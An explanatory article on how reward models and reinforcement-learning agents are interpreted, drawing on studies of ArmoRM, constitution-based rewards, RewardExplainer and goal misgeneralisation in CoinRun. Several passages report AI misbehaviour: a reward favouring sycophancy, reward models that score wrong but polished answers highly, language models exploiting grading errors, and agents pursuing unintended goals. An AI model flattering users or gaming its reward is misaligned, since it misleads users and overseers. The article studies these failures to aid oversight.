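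ArmoRM's readability did not lower its score on RewardBench, a test of how often reward models pick the better of two answers. ArmoRM scored 89.0, while the ordinary reward model it was built on scored 83.6 and a reward model more than forty times ArmoRM's size scored 89.3.

The parts of the breakdown add up to exactly the score that a language model would train on, but their names may not accurately describe what they measure. "Honesty" is whatever pattern in the network's internal activity best predicted the honesty ratings, and that could include a confident tone. The gating network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, and no one can read from them why it assigned a particular weight.

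ArmoRM's developers reported results only on RewardBench, so their experiments don't show what a language model would learn from ArmoRM. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a small Llama model on pairs of ArmoRM's objectives and measured the result with ArmoRM's own scores for five objectives. A higher honesty score in such a test could mean that the language model became more honest, or that it picked up phrases the honesty component overrates. Someone would have to check the answers by other means to tell which.

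People chose the named parts in ArmoRM in advance, when they decided what to rate. Around 2025, researchers began using *sparse autoencoders* to look for parts in the reward model's own network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any particular text. Someone then labels each feature by describing what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. The reward is typically a sum of these features with fixed weights, so each feature's contribution can again be calculated exactly, though its label is still a guess.

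Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, tested two reward models of this kind, SARM and WIMHF, against their own. SARM agreed with people's preferences 75.7% of the time and WIMHF 60.4%, compared with 83.5% for an ordinary reward model. To test the labels, they had a language model judge which of 200 examples fitted each label, and correlated the judgements with the activations. The correlations were weak, at 0.09 for SARM and 0.21 for WIMHF, though they designed the comparison around a different kind of model. They also point out that an autoencoder learns its features separately from the reward, so a feature may be real and still have little to do with what people prefer. They didn't train a language model on either reward.

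A readable feature can also become hard to interpret when the reward model combines it with other inputs. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four hand-made features to an ordinary reward model: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses the request, and how similar it is to the prompt. This made the model better at telling chosen answers from rejected ones. But the model also multiplies these features by the network's unreadable representation of the text, so the weight on length is only part of length's effect. Oprea and Bâra found that single features had weak effects and that their interactions influenced the preferences.

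### Changing one weight and training again

The most direct evidence on whether a readable reward explains a trained language model comes from Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*. They started from Claude's constitution, a long document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out principles for how its model Claude should behave. Using a language model, they turned it into 329 items, each describing one behaviour that a grader can score, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They used the 89 items that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust.

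The reward is a weighted sum of the item scores. The researchers had a language model rank candidate answers according to the constitution, then fitted the weights to these rankings. They did this for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model graded the items and ranked the answers for its own reward, so the weights describe how that model applies the constitution, which may differ from what the constitution's writers meant.

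The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings gave it a positive weight. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A mismatch like Gemma's would have been hard to notice in an ordinary reward model.

The researchers then changed selected weights and kept the others fixed. They picked the highest-scoring answer to each training prompt and trained the language model to imitate those answers. The prompts and candidate answers were the same for every version of the reward, so differences between the trained models came from the changed weights. This deals with the problem of features that are merely correlated with the ones that affect the model's behaviour.

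The trained models rated a piece of writing from 1 to 5 after being told by the user that the user liked or disliked it, and the gap between the two ratings measured sycophancy. The gap shrank as the penalty on sycophancy increased. The training material consisted of poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank for arguments. It didn't vanish, partly because the grader sometimes gives a flattering answer too low a sycophancy score, and a heavy penalty then favours that answer.

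Other weights had the expected effects too. Raising the reward for conservative argument and lowering it for liberal argument moved all three models towards conservative answers, including on political topics absent from the training data. Varying these weights gave Gemma and Qwen a political range at least as wide as that of the existing models the researchers compared. Raising the reward for fulfilling requests made the models more helpful and also more harmful, which is unsurprising because the researchers had selected prompts for these tests where the more helpful answer was the less safe one.

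A higher weight on helpfulness also made some models' answers more liberal, especially Gemma's when its reward leaned strongly conservative. An explanation that treated each weight as controlling one behaviour would have left out this side effect.

Another experiment compared the readable reward with ordinary neural reward models. The task was to recommend one of two occupations to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers flipped some of the judgements in the preference data towards the gender stereotype, then fitted both kinds of reward to the corrupted data. As the bias in the data grew, language models trained with the neural rewards recommended stereotypical jobs more often. They also recommended stereotypical films more often, although films hadn't appeared in this training. Language models trained with the readable reward hardly changed.

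The readable reward resisted the bias because none of its items records which group benefits. One item measures whether a model treats comparable people differently, but not whom the difference favours, so the fitted weights could not directly represent a preference for stereotypes. A missing feature can make a reward tree misleading, but here the omission helped, although the preference could still have entered through items that correlate with stereotypes.

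The explanation passed the test in these cases because the researchers could read a weight and correctly predict how changing it would affect a language model. They tested only a few of the 89 weights this way. A language model also scored every item, so readers can see how the scores are weighted and added, but not how the model arrived at each one. The training was also gentle, since the language models imitated good answers from a fixed pool and didn't search for ever higher scores. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether the weights would predict behaviour as well under reinforcement learning, where a language model can find answers that exploit mistakes in the grading.

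### Experts for different kinds of question

ArmoRM and the constitution-based reward both need someone to name the parts beforehand. Wang and colleagues asked whether a reward model can develop meaningful parts from plain comparisons. Their model has several scorers, called experts, and a router that sets the experts' weights for each prompt:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k(x)\,r_k(x,y).$$

The experts all end up doing much the same thing when trained in the usual way, and the router weights them almost equally. The researchers added three terms to the training objective. The first favours giving most of the weight to a few experts for each prompt, the second favours using all the experts about equally overall, and the third penalises experts whose scores agree too much.

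They first tried this with five experts on questions from the website Reddit, which they sorted into academic, professional, cooking and fiction without telling the model. The changes in the objective made a large difference:

| | Usual training | With the three terms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an expert's top 50 prompts from its main category | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Expert's accuracy in that category, compared with the average expert | −0.4 points | +5.6 points |
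| Accuracy of the whole reward model | 72.9% | 70.2% |

The cooking expert received 88% of the weight for a question about whether to leave chopped garlic for ten minutes before cooking. The professional expert received 99% for a question from a flat owner whose neighbours kept calling the police.

These labels show where an expert's score counts, but very little about what the expert rewards. Someone who learns that the cooking expert scored the garlic answer still doesn't know whether a good answer needs chemistry, brevity or a recipe. Each expert is a list of weights on the network's unreadable internal features. A label like "cooking" is easier to verify than ArmoRM's "honesty", but it explains less.

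A second experiment dealt more directly with the qualities of answers. Its data covered 40 attributes, such as clarity and creativity, and the preferred answer depended on which attribute the prompt stated. After training, the researchers removed the attribute from the prompt and instead raised the weight of the expert most associated with it. Giving that expert all the weight corrected more than 60% of the choices the model had got wrong without the expert. Raising the weight of a random expert also changed many choices, so part of the effect comes simply from having experts that differ.

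They also trained language models on a small scale. They adjusted the router using 50 examples of one attribute, left the experts unchanged, and then used the adjusted reward for reinforcement learning. In comparisons on creativity, the resulting language model won 53.0% of the time and one trained on the unadjusted reward won 45.5%. For scientific rigour, the figures were 52.0% and 44.5%. This shows that changing the router's weights can affect the language model's behaviour, though the effect was modest and was tested on only two attributes. The experiment doesn't test whether the experts' labels are accurate, because the adjustment could give more weight to any experts that fitted the examples, whatever their labels.

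### Scoring every word there is

Most reward models have no readable parts, so researchers have to study them through their scores. Christian and colleagues noticed that they could test every possible one-word answer. A language model's vocabulary consists of *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, symbols and bits of code. There are about 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 family and 256,000 in that of Google's Gemma 2. The researchers had ten leading public reward models score every token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then ranked the scores.

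This method doesn't require anyone to think of good test cases. The ranking is complete within its narrow limits, and it shows the reward model's real outputs.

Two reward models from the same developer had quite different rankings. The Gemma-based model ranked variants of "love" near the top, along with "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also high. At the bottom, the Gemma-based model had many slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model had mostly fragments of computer code.

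Both also ranked neutral words for minority groups near the bottom. The researchers compared this with a human ranking from a website where more than 12,000 people had compared things, people and concepts in pairs. Out of more than 7,000 entries, "Black people" ranked about 203rd among humans and about 6,590th on average among the reward models. The researchers think the likely cause is that such words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe answers that people reject, so training to avoid harm lowers the reward model's scores for the words themselves. The website's users weren't a representative sample, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

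More subtly, common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word is, this still held for five of the ten reward models on the original question, and for eight when they asked for the worst thing ever. The scores for "best" and "worst" weren't opposites, since "sonder" and evasive answers like "depends" scored well for both.

It is uncertain how much of this a user would notice. The researchers did not train a language model, and they say it is unclear how these biases interact with the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under the formula, a bias towards common words would count twice, because the starting model already makes those words likely and the reward would make them even more likely. The bias against certain groups' names might matter little in one-word answers, which would rarely contain those names anyway,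 but much more in longer answers. When the researchers looked at the word probabilities of some trained language models, common words like "The" and "A" dominated, as expected if the starting model's tendencies survive training, though a different prompt might have given more comparable results.

In the follow-up, Christian and colleagues studied the difference between "love" and "freedom" using 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists use to measure an interest in relationships (love, friends) and in personal achievement (success, skills). Reward models based on Gemma ranked the relationship words higher and the achievement words lower than reward models based on Llama did. When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

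The same difference appeared in the language models from which these reward models were built, even before they were trained to follow instructions. The researchers also trained their own reward models from both families, using the same preference data and settings, and the difference persisted. Part of what a reward model rewards therefore comes from the language model it was built from, rather than from the people who made the comparisons or the developers who collected them.

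This makes it harder to explain a trained language model. If a chatbot built on Llama talks a lot about freedom, the habit may come from the starting model, from a reward model that was also built on Llama, or from the people whose preferences the reward model learned. The formula separates the first source from the other two, since it has one term for the starting model and one for the reward. Christian and colleagues argue that the biases will reach the language models trained on these rewards. They point out that achievement words make up on average 2.3 of the ten highest-scoring tokens for Llama-based reward models and none for Gemma-based ones, but these scores cover only the reward term, not the starting model's.

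### Stating a rule and testing it

A list of words doesn't explain why a reward model prefers one long answer to another. One approach, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), states the reasons by compressing a set of preferences into principles in ordinary language. It derives a constitution from people's choices, whereas Gaebler and colleagues derived a reward from a constitution.

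Such principles explain the preference data. A reward model trained on the same data may have learned something else that fits it just as well, like the gridworld network that rewarded the absence of a goal, and it also inherits biases from its base model that are not in the comparisons. The principles are an even less direct explanation of a language model trained on that reward. Gaebler and colleagues note that researchers have mostly recovered principles, rubrics and features for interpretation and diagnosis, and have given comparatively little attention to using them to steer a language model.

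*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests its explanations on the reward model itself. A language model receives a prompt and two answers with different scores, and writes three short rules for what earned the higher score, such as "gives a step-by-step explanation". Another language model then adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that answer's score. Each edit should leave the rest of the answer unchanged.

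The researchers used the results for training as well. They taught their explainer to favour rules that had passed both tests over rules that hadn't. These are the success rates for one of the three reward models they studied, with a small Qwen model as the explainer. The first row is an earlier method by Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), which picks its reasons from a fixed list of attributes:

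| Source of the rules | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| RewardExplainer | 65% | 59% | 48% |

Training on the test results clearly helped, but more than half of the best explainer's rules still failed at least one of the two tests. In a weaker test, a judge used a rule to predict which of two answers scored higher, and was right 92% of the time. Checking an explanation only by prediction would make it look nearly twice as good as it is, because a rule can describe a real difference between two answers without being the reason for their scores.

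Passing both tests isn't proof either, because any score change in the right direction is enough to pass, however small, and a rewrite can change more than it should.

In one case, the prompt is to solve $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, for which the solution is $v = -1$. An answer of 4 scored 2.4, while an answer of 24, with numbered steps that contain an elementary mistake, scored 4.8. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the first answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the second lowered its score by 3.6. The reward model evidently gives higher scores to answers that look like worked solutions, even when the working is wrong. In another case, someone asks why cattle can fly. Putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of a muddled answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, even though the answer later mentioned that cattle have wings.

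From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers collected six biases that could reward the appearance of quality. They illustrate them by rewriting the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy", which already says everything the question asked for:

| What the reward model favours | How the example changes |
|---|---|
| Padding | repeats the same point in other words |
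| Polished, formal style | "expect" becomes "anticipate an accuracy level of" |
| Repeating the user's own details | opens by mentioning the earlier accuracy of 68% |
| Going beyond the question | adds a remark about other ways of measuring performance |
| Decisive wording | "can expect" becomes "should expect" |
| Precise statements of uncertainty | adds that confidence is roughly 80–90% |

To correct such biases, they added the same flourishes to answers that people had rejected, and trained the reward models further to keep preferring the better answer. On a test of resistance to such flourishes, RM-Mistral-7B rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement came from more data and about 2.5 points came from knowing the biases. For the other two reward models, knowing the biases added about 3 points and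 less than half a point.

These results are about reward models. He and colleagues didn't report training a language model on the reward model before and after the correction and comparing how often it pads its answers. The formula gives some reason to expect an effect. If a padded answer scores 0.5 higher than a plain one and $\beta$ is 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the padded answer relative to the plain one by about 150. Whether users see more padding then depends on how often the starting model padded its answers.

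## Why does knowing the reward not settle what the agent will do?

A language model's old habits stand between its reward and its behaviour. An agent that starts untrained has no old habits, but its reward still leaves much of its behaviour open, even if we assume that the agent really does try to maximise it. (Some trained agents may pursue something else, which is a separate problem.)

### The same reward in a different world

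The courier robot walks through the water if someone lengthens its dry route from 7 steps to 10, or if a door in the dry corridor is often shut. Its choice depends on the floor plan as well as the penalty of 6 for a wet floor, because the floor plan determines how many steps it takes to stay dry.

Septon and colleagues had to deal with this when they trained three Pac-Man agents to have different priorities. The agent gets 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, 20 for the first ghost it eats after a power pill and more for the next ones, and −10 for dying. An agent trained on these rewards concentrated on normal pills, because the maze contains so many of them. To get agents with other priorities, the researchers multiplied the rewards by very different weights. After the weighting, the three agents had these rewards and preferences:

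| Normal pill | Power pill | First ghost | Dying | What the agent preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | −10 | normal pills, then power pills, then ghosts |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | power pills, then normal pills and ghosts equally |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 | −0.1 | ghosts, then normal pills, then power pills |

In the first row, the order of preference is the reverse of the order of the rewards. In the second, a ghost is worth 20 normal pills, but the agent had no preference between the two. In the third, a power pill is worth five normal pills but still comes last in the order of preference. Interpreting these orders also takes some knowledge of the game. Pac-Man can only eat ghosts after eating a power pill, so the agent in the third row presumably went after power pills too, in order to eat ghosts.

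A readable reward can still lead to surprising behaviour for the same reason. Bewley and Lecue learned a reward tree for landing a spacecraft from one person's live feedback. The first tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground, whatever the vertical speed. The quickest way to get close to the ground is to fall, so the agent kept up a high speed all the way down and crashed, even though the reward looked reasonable for a landing. To predict this from the tree, a reader would have had to think about gravity. In a second run, the researchers spread the same amount of feedback over more of the training, which gave the person time to react to what the agent was doing. The new tree rewarded slow descent and penalised sinking faster than 0.55, and the agent slowed down as it approached the ground.

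### Was it the reward or the training?

A spacecraft can also crash because its agent never learned to use the engines properly, and the two failures look alike from the outside. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) describes the Optimization Verification test for telling them apart. The test applies to any system that learns a scoring function and then searches for a high-scoring output, a design pattern Ng calls very common in AI. For example, if a translation program produces a bad translation, an engineer can have the program score both that translation and a better one. If the better one scores higher, the scoring function is right and the search failed to find the better translation. Otherwise, the scoring function is at fault.

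An engineer can diagnose an agent's poor behaviour by comparing its trajectory with a better one, perhaps flown by a human pilot. If the better trajectory has a higher return under the learned reward, the engineer needs to improve the learning algorithm, and otherwise the reward function.

Suppose the courier robot crosses the wet floor and the office staff wish it hadn't. Someone steers it down the 7-step dry route by remote control and adds up the rewards. The total is 3, compared with 1 for the robot's own route, so the training failed. If the learned penalty for the wet floor had been 2 instead of 6, the robot's own route would have totalled 5. The penalty would then need correcting, and more training wouldn't help.

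The first reward for the spacecraft would fail this test. A gentle descent takes longer than a crash, so the spacecraft spends fewer steps near the ground. A reward for low height alone therefore gives a gentle descent no more reward than a crash, and probably less. With more training, the agent would have become better at falling but would not have learned to land gently.

The test is less conclusive for RoboCar, the simulated car whose learned reward favoured facing away from the goal. Its tree still gave the highest reward for being at the goal. A car that drove there and stayed would probably have had a higher return than one that drove off in the wrong direction, so by this test the problem was the training. But the faulty rules had discouraged the agent from exploring, so either correcting them or making it explore more might have fixed its behaviour.

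An agent with a good objective and a good learning algorithm can still fail if it learned from an inaccurate model of the world. In Ng's helicopter example, the helicopter learns in a simulator by minimising the squared distance between its actual and desired positions. If the simulator models the wind incorrectly, the real helicopter may crash.

The test also needs a trajectory better than the agent's for comparison, which is hard to get in tasks where nobody can outperform the agent. If outcomes depend partly on chance, one pair of trajectories isn't enough either.

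Good behaviour doesn't show that the reward is sound, because an agent that optimises badly may not have found the reward's flaws yet. Bewley and Lecue's first spacecraft agent soon scored very well on its learned reward. They stopped updating that reward after episode 100, and the agent's score on the hand-written reward then gradually fell as training continued.

### Low error and high regret

As an agent gets better at collecting a learned reward, its behaviour moves away from the data used to learn that reward. Bewley and Lecue saw signs of this in their maze, where learned and true returns agreed fairly well on the trajectories used to learn the tree, but less well on those of an agent trained on it.

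Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, use the term *error-regret mismatch* for a learned reward that has low error on the data but produces a policy with high regret. High regret means that the policy's true return falls far short of the best possible. The researchers proved that a sufficiently low expected error on test data guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. But no fixed level of expected error is low enough to guarantee this for every realistic data distribution.

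The results are compatible because the data determine how low the learned reward's error must be to ensure low regret. Suppose the courier robot can also take a two-step short cut whose second step goes through a server room. The true reward for that step is −50, because a robot in there can cause an outage. The short cut then returns $10 - 1 - 50 = -41$, and the dry route, which returns 3, is still the best. Suppose also that the learned reward is right everywhere except in the server room, where it gives −1, as for any ordinary step. The short cut returns 8 under the learned reward, so the robot takes it on every trip, with a regret of 44.

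If one recorded step in 10,000 goes through the server room, the average error on the data is 49/10,000, or 0.0049. To keep the robot out, the learned reward for that step has to be below −6, so it must be wrong by less than 44. With these data, an average error below 0.0044 is therefore low enough, if the reward is wrong nowhere else. But if only one recorded step in 100,000 goes through the server room, the same disastrous reward has an average error of 0.00049, which is well below 0.0044. The disastrous reward can meet any threshold above zero if visits to the server room are rare enough in the data.

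Developers of language models penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, which should help to keep it near the data. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist even with such penalties. We can see why from the formula for the ideal trained model. Suppose the starting model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 2 points above all the others. A mistake this rare hardly affects the reward model's average error. But with $\beta = 0.1$, ideal training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the trained model gives it more than 99% of the time.

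With $\beta = 1$, the probability of the harmful answer would stay at about seven in a million, but a penalty that strong would also hold back changes that the developers want. Real training might never sample such a rare answer, so the danger in this example is probably smaller than the formula implies.

### Which outcomes lie behind a choice?

Like TalkToAgent's bars, a simulator can show where the agent goes but not what it expected when it chose. The two can differ if, for example, the agent learned from too little experience or in a different environment.

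Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, record what they call the agent's intended outcomes, which are the future states that its action values take into account. For each action $a$ in each state $s$, the agent keeps a *belief map* $H(s,a)$. This is a list of how often it expects to reach every state and take every action there, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates an action value, it updates the map in the same way:

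$$H(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,H(s,a) + \alpha\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,H(s',a')\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ counts the present step, and $a'$ is the action with the highest value in the next state. The usual update for action values is the same, but with the reward in place of the count. If the agent stores expected visits and action values in tables that start at zero, multiplying each expected visit count by its reward and summing gives exactly the action value. For the courier at the junction, seven steps at −1 and one delivery at 10 give an action value of 3, and the map shows no visits to the wet floor.

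Nobody can reconstruct the map from the action values after training, because many different futures can produce the same value. With a wet-floor penalty of 4, for example, the courier's two routes both have a value of 3, which doesn't show which one the robot expects to take. Yau and colleagues use a tie of this kind in their proof and conclude that the agent has to record the map during training. The proof covers only environments with more than one optimal policy, and only methods that use nothing but the values. Someone with a simulator can still see which way the agent goes, though not what it learned to expect.

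In their blackjack example, two agents had the same reward, but one had learned from a small, fixed stock of experience and stopped taking cards too early. Its belief map showed that it expected to go bust after taking a card more often than the well-trained agent did. The shared reward couldn't have explained why the agents played differently, but the map suggested that this learned expectation was the reason.

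Subtracting one map from another shows what the agent expects to change if it acts differently. In a game where a taxi has to collect and deliver a passenger, the maps for the two best actions showed two equally good routes. In another state, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

Belief maps are large. To balance a pole on a cart, the agent's network outputs two numbers, one for each action. The network for the belief maps outputs 648, even though the researchers grouped all possible situations into only 162 coarse states. With neural networks, the maps also no longer match the action values exactly, so a map could misrepresent what the agent's choice was based on. Yau and colleagues consider the method best suited to small problems whose states are easy to picture. For larger problems, they suggest recording human concepts instead of states, so that a chess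 program could explain a move by pointing to a pinned knight it expects later in the game.

### Which reward comes when?

A forecast of rewards is much smaller than a forecast of states. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits each action value by time. The agent's network outputs the expected reward for each of the next $N$ steps, plus the total expected reward for all later steps. These numbers add up to the action value.

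In their example, a drone can fly down and collect four coins worth 1 each, or fly up to a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying down has a value of 3.52 and flying up has a value of 3.26. The forecasts show where the difference comes from:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |

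Both routes collect 4 points in total, so the drone flies down only because it reaches the coins sooner that way. Someone who added up the rewards without discounting them would have expected a tie.

The researchers used 40-step forecasts for Atari games. In Breakout, the forecast predicted a reward about every 15 steps, which fits a game where the agent has to wait for the ball to come back. In the submarine game Seaquest, they compared the forecasts for firing and for doing nothing. The predicted reward came slightly sooner with firing, and after that the two forecasts were the same, so the choice affected only the timing.

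An existing agent needs more training, five million steps in these experiments, before it can produce such forecasts. The retrained agents scored about as well as the originals or slightly better, and training ran about 10% slower. But the forecasts describe the retrained agent, which may not always make the same choices as the original. The forecast rewards are also unlabelled, which proved to be a drawback in the later user study.

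People often explain an action by what it makes possible next. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which 30 people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations of the agents' behaviour. Many of these explanations referred to a later action that the present one enables, such as building barracks to train soldiers. The researchers then generated explanations of this form automatically by combining a causal diagram of the game, which leads from actions to rewards, with a prediction of the later action. In a study with 90 people, these explanations gave better results than two earlier kinds.

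The causal diagram supplies the knowledge of the world that a reward function lacks, but the method can't work without such a diagram. A causal model of the game also shows only why an action would be good, not why the agent chose it. To get closer to the agent's reasons, the researchers fitted a small decision tree to its recorded choices. Like other readable stand-ins, the tree may differ from the network.

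### Contrasts and habits

If people already know how somebody else would do a task, it may be enough to tell them where the agent differs. The office staff might learn that the robot takes the same route as their old human courier except when the floor is wet. They would then know what to expect without working it out from rewards and floor plans.

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this idea with a maze. Participants memorised the simple strategy of a player called Alice and then used decision trees to predict another player's moves. Some trees showed every move, while others showed "same as Alice" wherever the two players' moves matched.

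Whenever the full trees were the same size as the contrastive ones or smaller, people either answered faster with them or found them easier. Even when the full tree had 9 or 10 leaves and the contrastive one only 4 or 5, there was no significant difference. Having to keep Alice's strategy in mind may have cancelled out the benefit of a shorter tree. The study didn't test policies too complicated for a full tree to fit on a screen, and contrasts could still help with those. The researchers also excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so the results may not apply to people who find such trees hard to read.

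Either kind of tree directly shows what the agent does in each situation, which a reward function doesn't, but neither shows why. The trees in this study were accurate because the researchers had generated the policies from a few simple rules. For a trained network, someone would first have to find a small tree that matches it.

Often people want an explanation of a habit rather than of one choice or a whole policy. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, imagine a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of requests. No single choice needs explaining, because there is nothing wrong with the song. They propose to define a habit by a *behaviour measure*, which is any function that assigns a number to a policy. For tailgating, the measure could be

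$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}\big[1 - \pi(\text{slow down}\mid o)\big],$$

where $D$ is a fixed set of situations in which the agent's car is close behind another. The measure is 1 if the agent never slows down in these situations and 0 if it always does.

The main example is an agent that learns to drive on a simulated motorway. It loses 1 for a collision and gains up to 0.4 per step for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. Over the first four million steps of training, it learned to drive slowly in the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 4% to 85%. It then learned to speed up and had more collisions, although the reward function had not changed. Driving at 30 metres per second instead of 20 earns an extra 0.4 per step, so three such steps make up for the collision penalty, though not for any later reward that the collision cuts off.

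Rachum and colleagues measured the new habit by picking six situations in which the agent had sped up or changed lanes and then crashed two steps later, and averaging the probabilities of those actions. They describe how three existing methods could explain such a number. The first would identify the training experiences that raised it, the second the observed features it depends on, and the third the smallest change to the policy that would lower it. They haven't implemented any of these methods, so they have made the question precise but haven't answered it yet.

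The main drawback is that someone has to choose the situations. One agent may pull out to overtake 20 metres behind the next car and another at 10 metres, and a measure based on 20 metres would miss the second agent's overtaking. The set may also include situations that the agent never gets into, and anything strange it would do there would still count. With a fixed set, the measure takes less computation because nobody has to run the agent. But the measure doesn't depend on how often the agent gets into those situations, so a car that always tailgates would get the same value on a crowded motorway as on an empty one, even though there are no cars to hit on the empty one.

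## Does a trained agent pursue the reward it was trained on?

When we explain an agent's behaviour by its reward function, we assume that the agent is trying to collect that reward. Some agents are built to do this, but for others it is a guess about what training has produced, and experiments have shown that the guess can be wrong.

### Two meanings of "because of the reward"

The planner that flew the simulated aircraft uses its reward function at every step. In state $s$, it looks for the sequence of $H$ actions that achieves

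$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1})\right],\qquad s_0 = s,$$

where $R$ is the reward tree and a learned model of flight predicts the later states. The planner can't try every sequence, so it draws a batch at random, keeps the ones with the highest predicted returns, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. Bewley and colleagues liked this design partly because, when new preferences changed the tree, the planner could use the new tree straight away and keep its model of flight.

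A policy network uses the reward only during training. In a simple version of the method, called a policy gradient, the network's weights $\theta$ change after a trip by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(G-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $G$ is the trip's return, $b$ is the average return and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the courier robot starts by taking each corridor half the time, so its average return is 2. A dry trip returns 3, which is 1 above average, so the update makes the dry corridor more likely. If the network has just one adjustable number per corridor and $\eta$ is 0.1, the probability rises from 50% to 52.5%. A wet trip returns 1 below average and has the same effect. After many trips the robot nearly always stays dry. The penalty of 6 affected the network only through these changes.

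Agents that choose by action values, like the ones with reward bars, fall in between. They compare forecasts of reward when they choose, but they learned those forecasts during training, so changing the reward function has no effect until they learn again.

"The robot took the dry corridor because of the penalty" can therefore mean two things. If the robot uses a planner, it means that the planner took the penalty into account when choosing the route. If the robot uses a policy network, it means that training with the penalty favoured networks that turn into the dry corridor. This second explanation can be correct, and we can use it to predict what retraining with a lower penalty would do. But it doesn't identify what the network responds to, which we need to know to predict its behaviour in a building unlike the ones it trained in.

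### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The reward function gives 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with many different layouts, but always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

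The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new environment, the agent keeps its skills but acts as if it had a different goal, and so earns little reward. This happened in CoinRun even though the reward was correct. RoboCar had the opposite problem. Its learned reward was wrong, so it collected plenty of that reward while driving away from the goal.

The size of the effect is easy to misjudge because an agent running through a level hits some coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

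Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more often when 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them everywhere. The reward function was the same in all these experiments, so it can't alone explain why some agents went for the coin and others for the end of the level.

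Agents learned other wrong goals in other environments. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The training reward covered neither object, so it doesn't determine which choice is right. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory. The agent had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, although there was no mistake in the reward.

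### The actor and the critic disagree

Each CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates the future return and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference.

In the next experiment, the agent could pass through the wall at the end. The critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor with the same goal as the critic would have stopped there or come back, but this one went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far. Although the reward was for getting the coin, the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

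Explanations that use an agent's value estimates can mislead. Reward bars are faithful when the agent chooses actions by the values they show, but anyone who drew them from this critic would wrongly predict that the agent stops at the wall.

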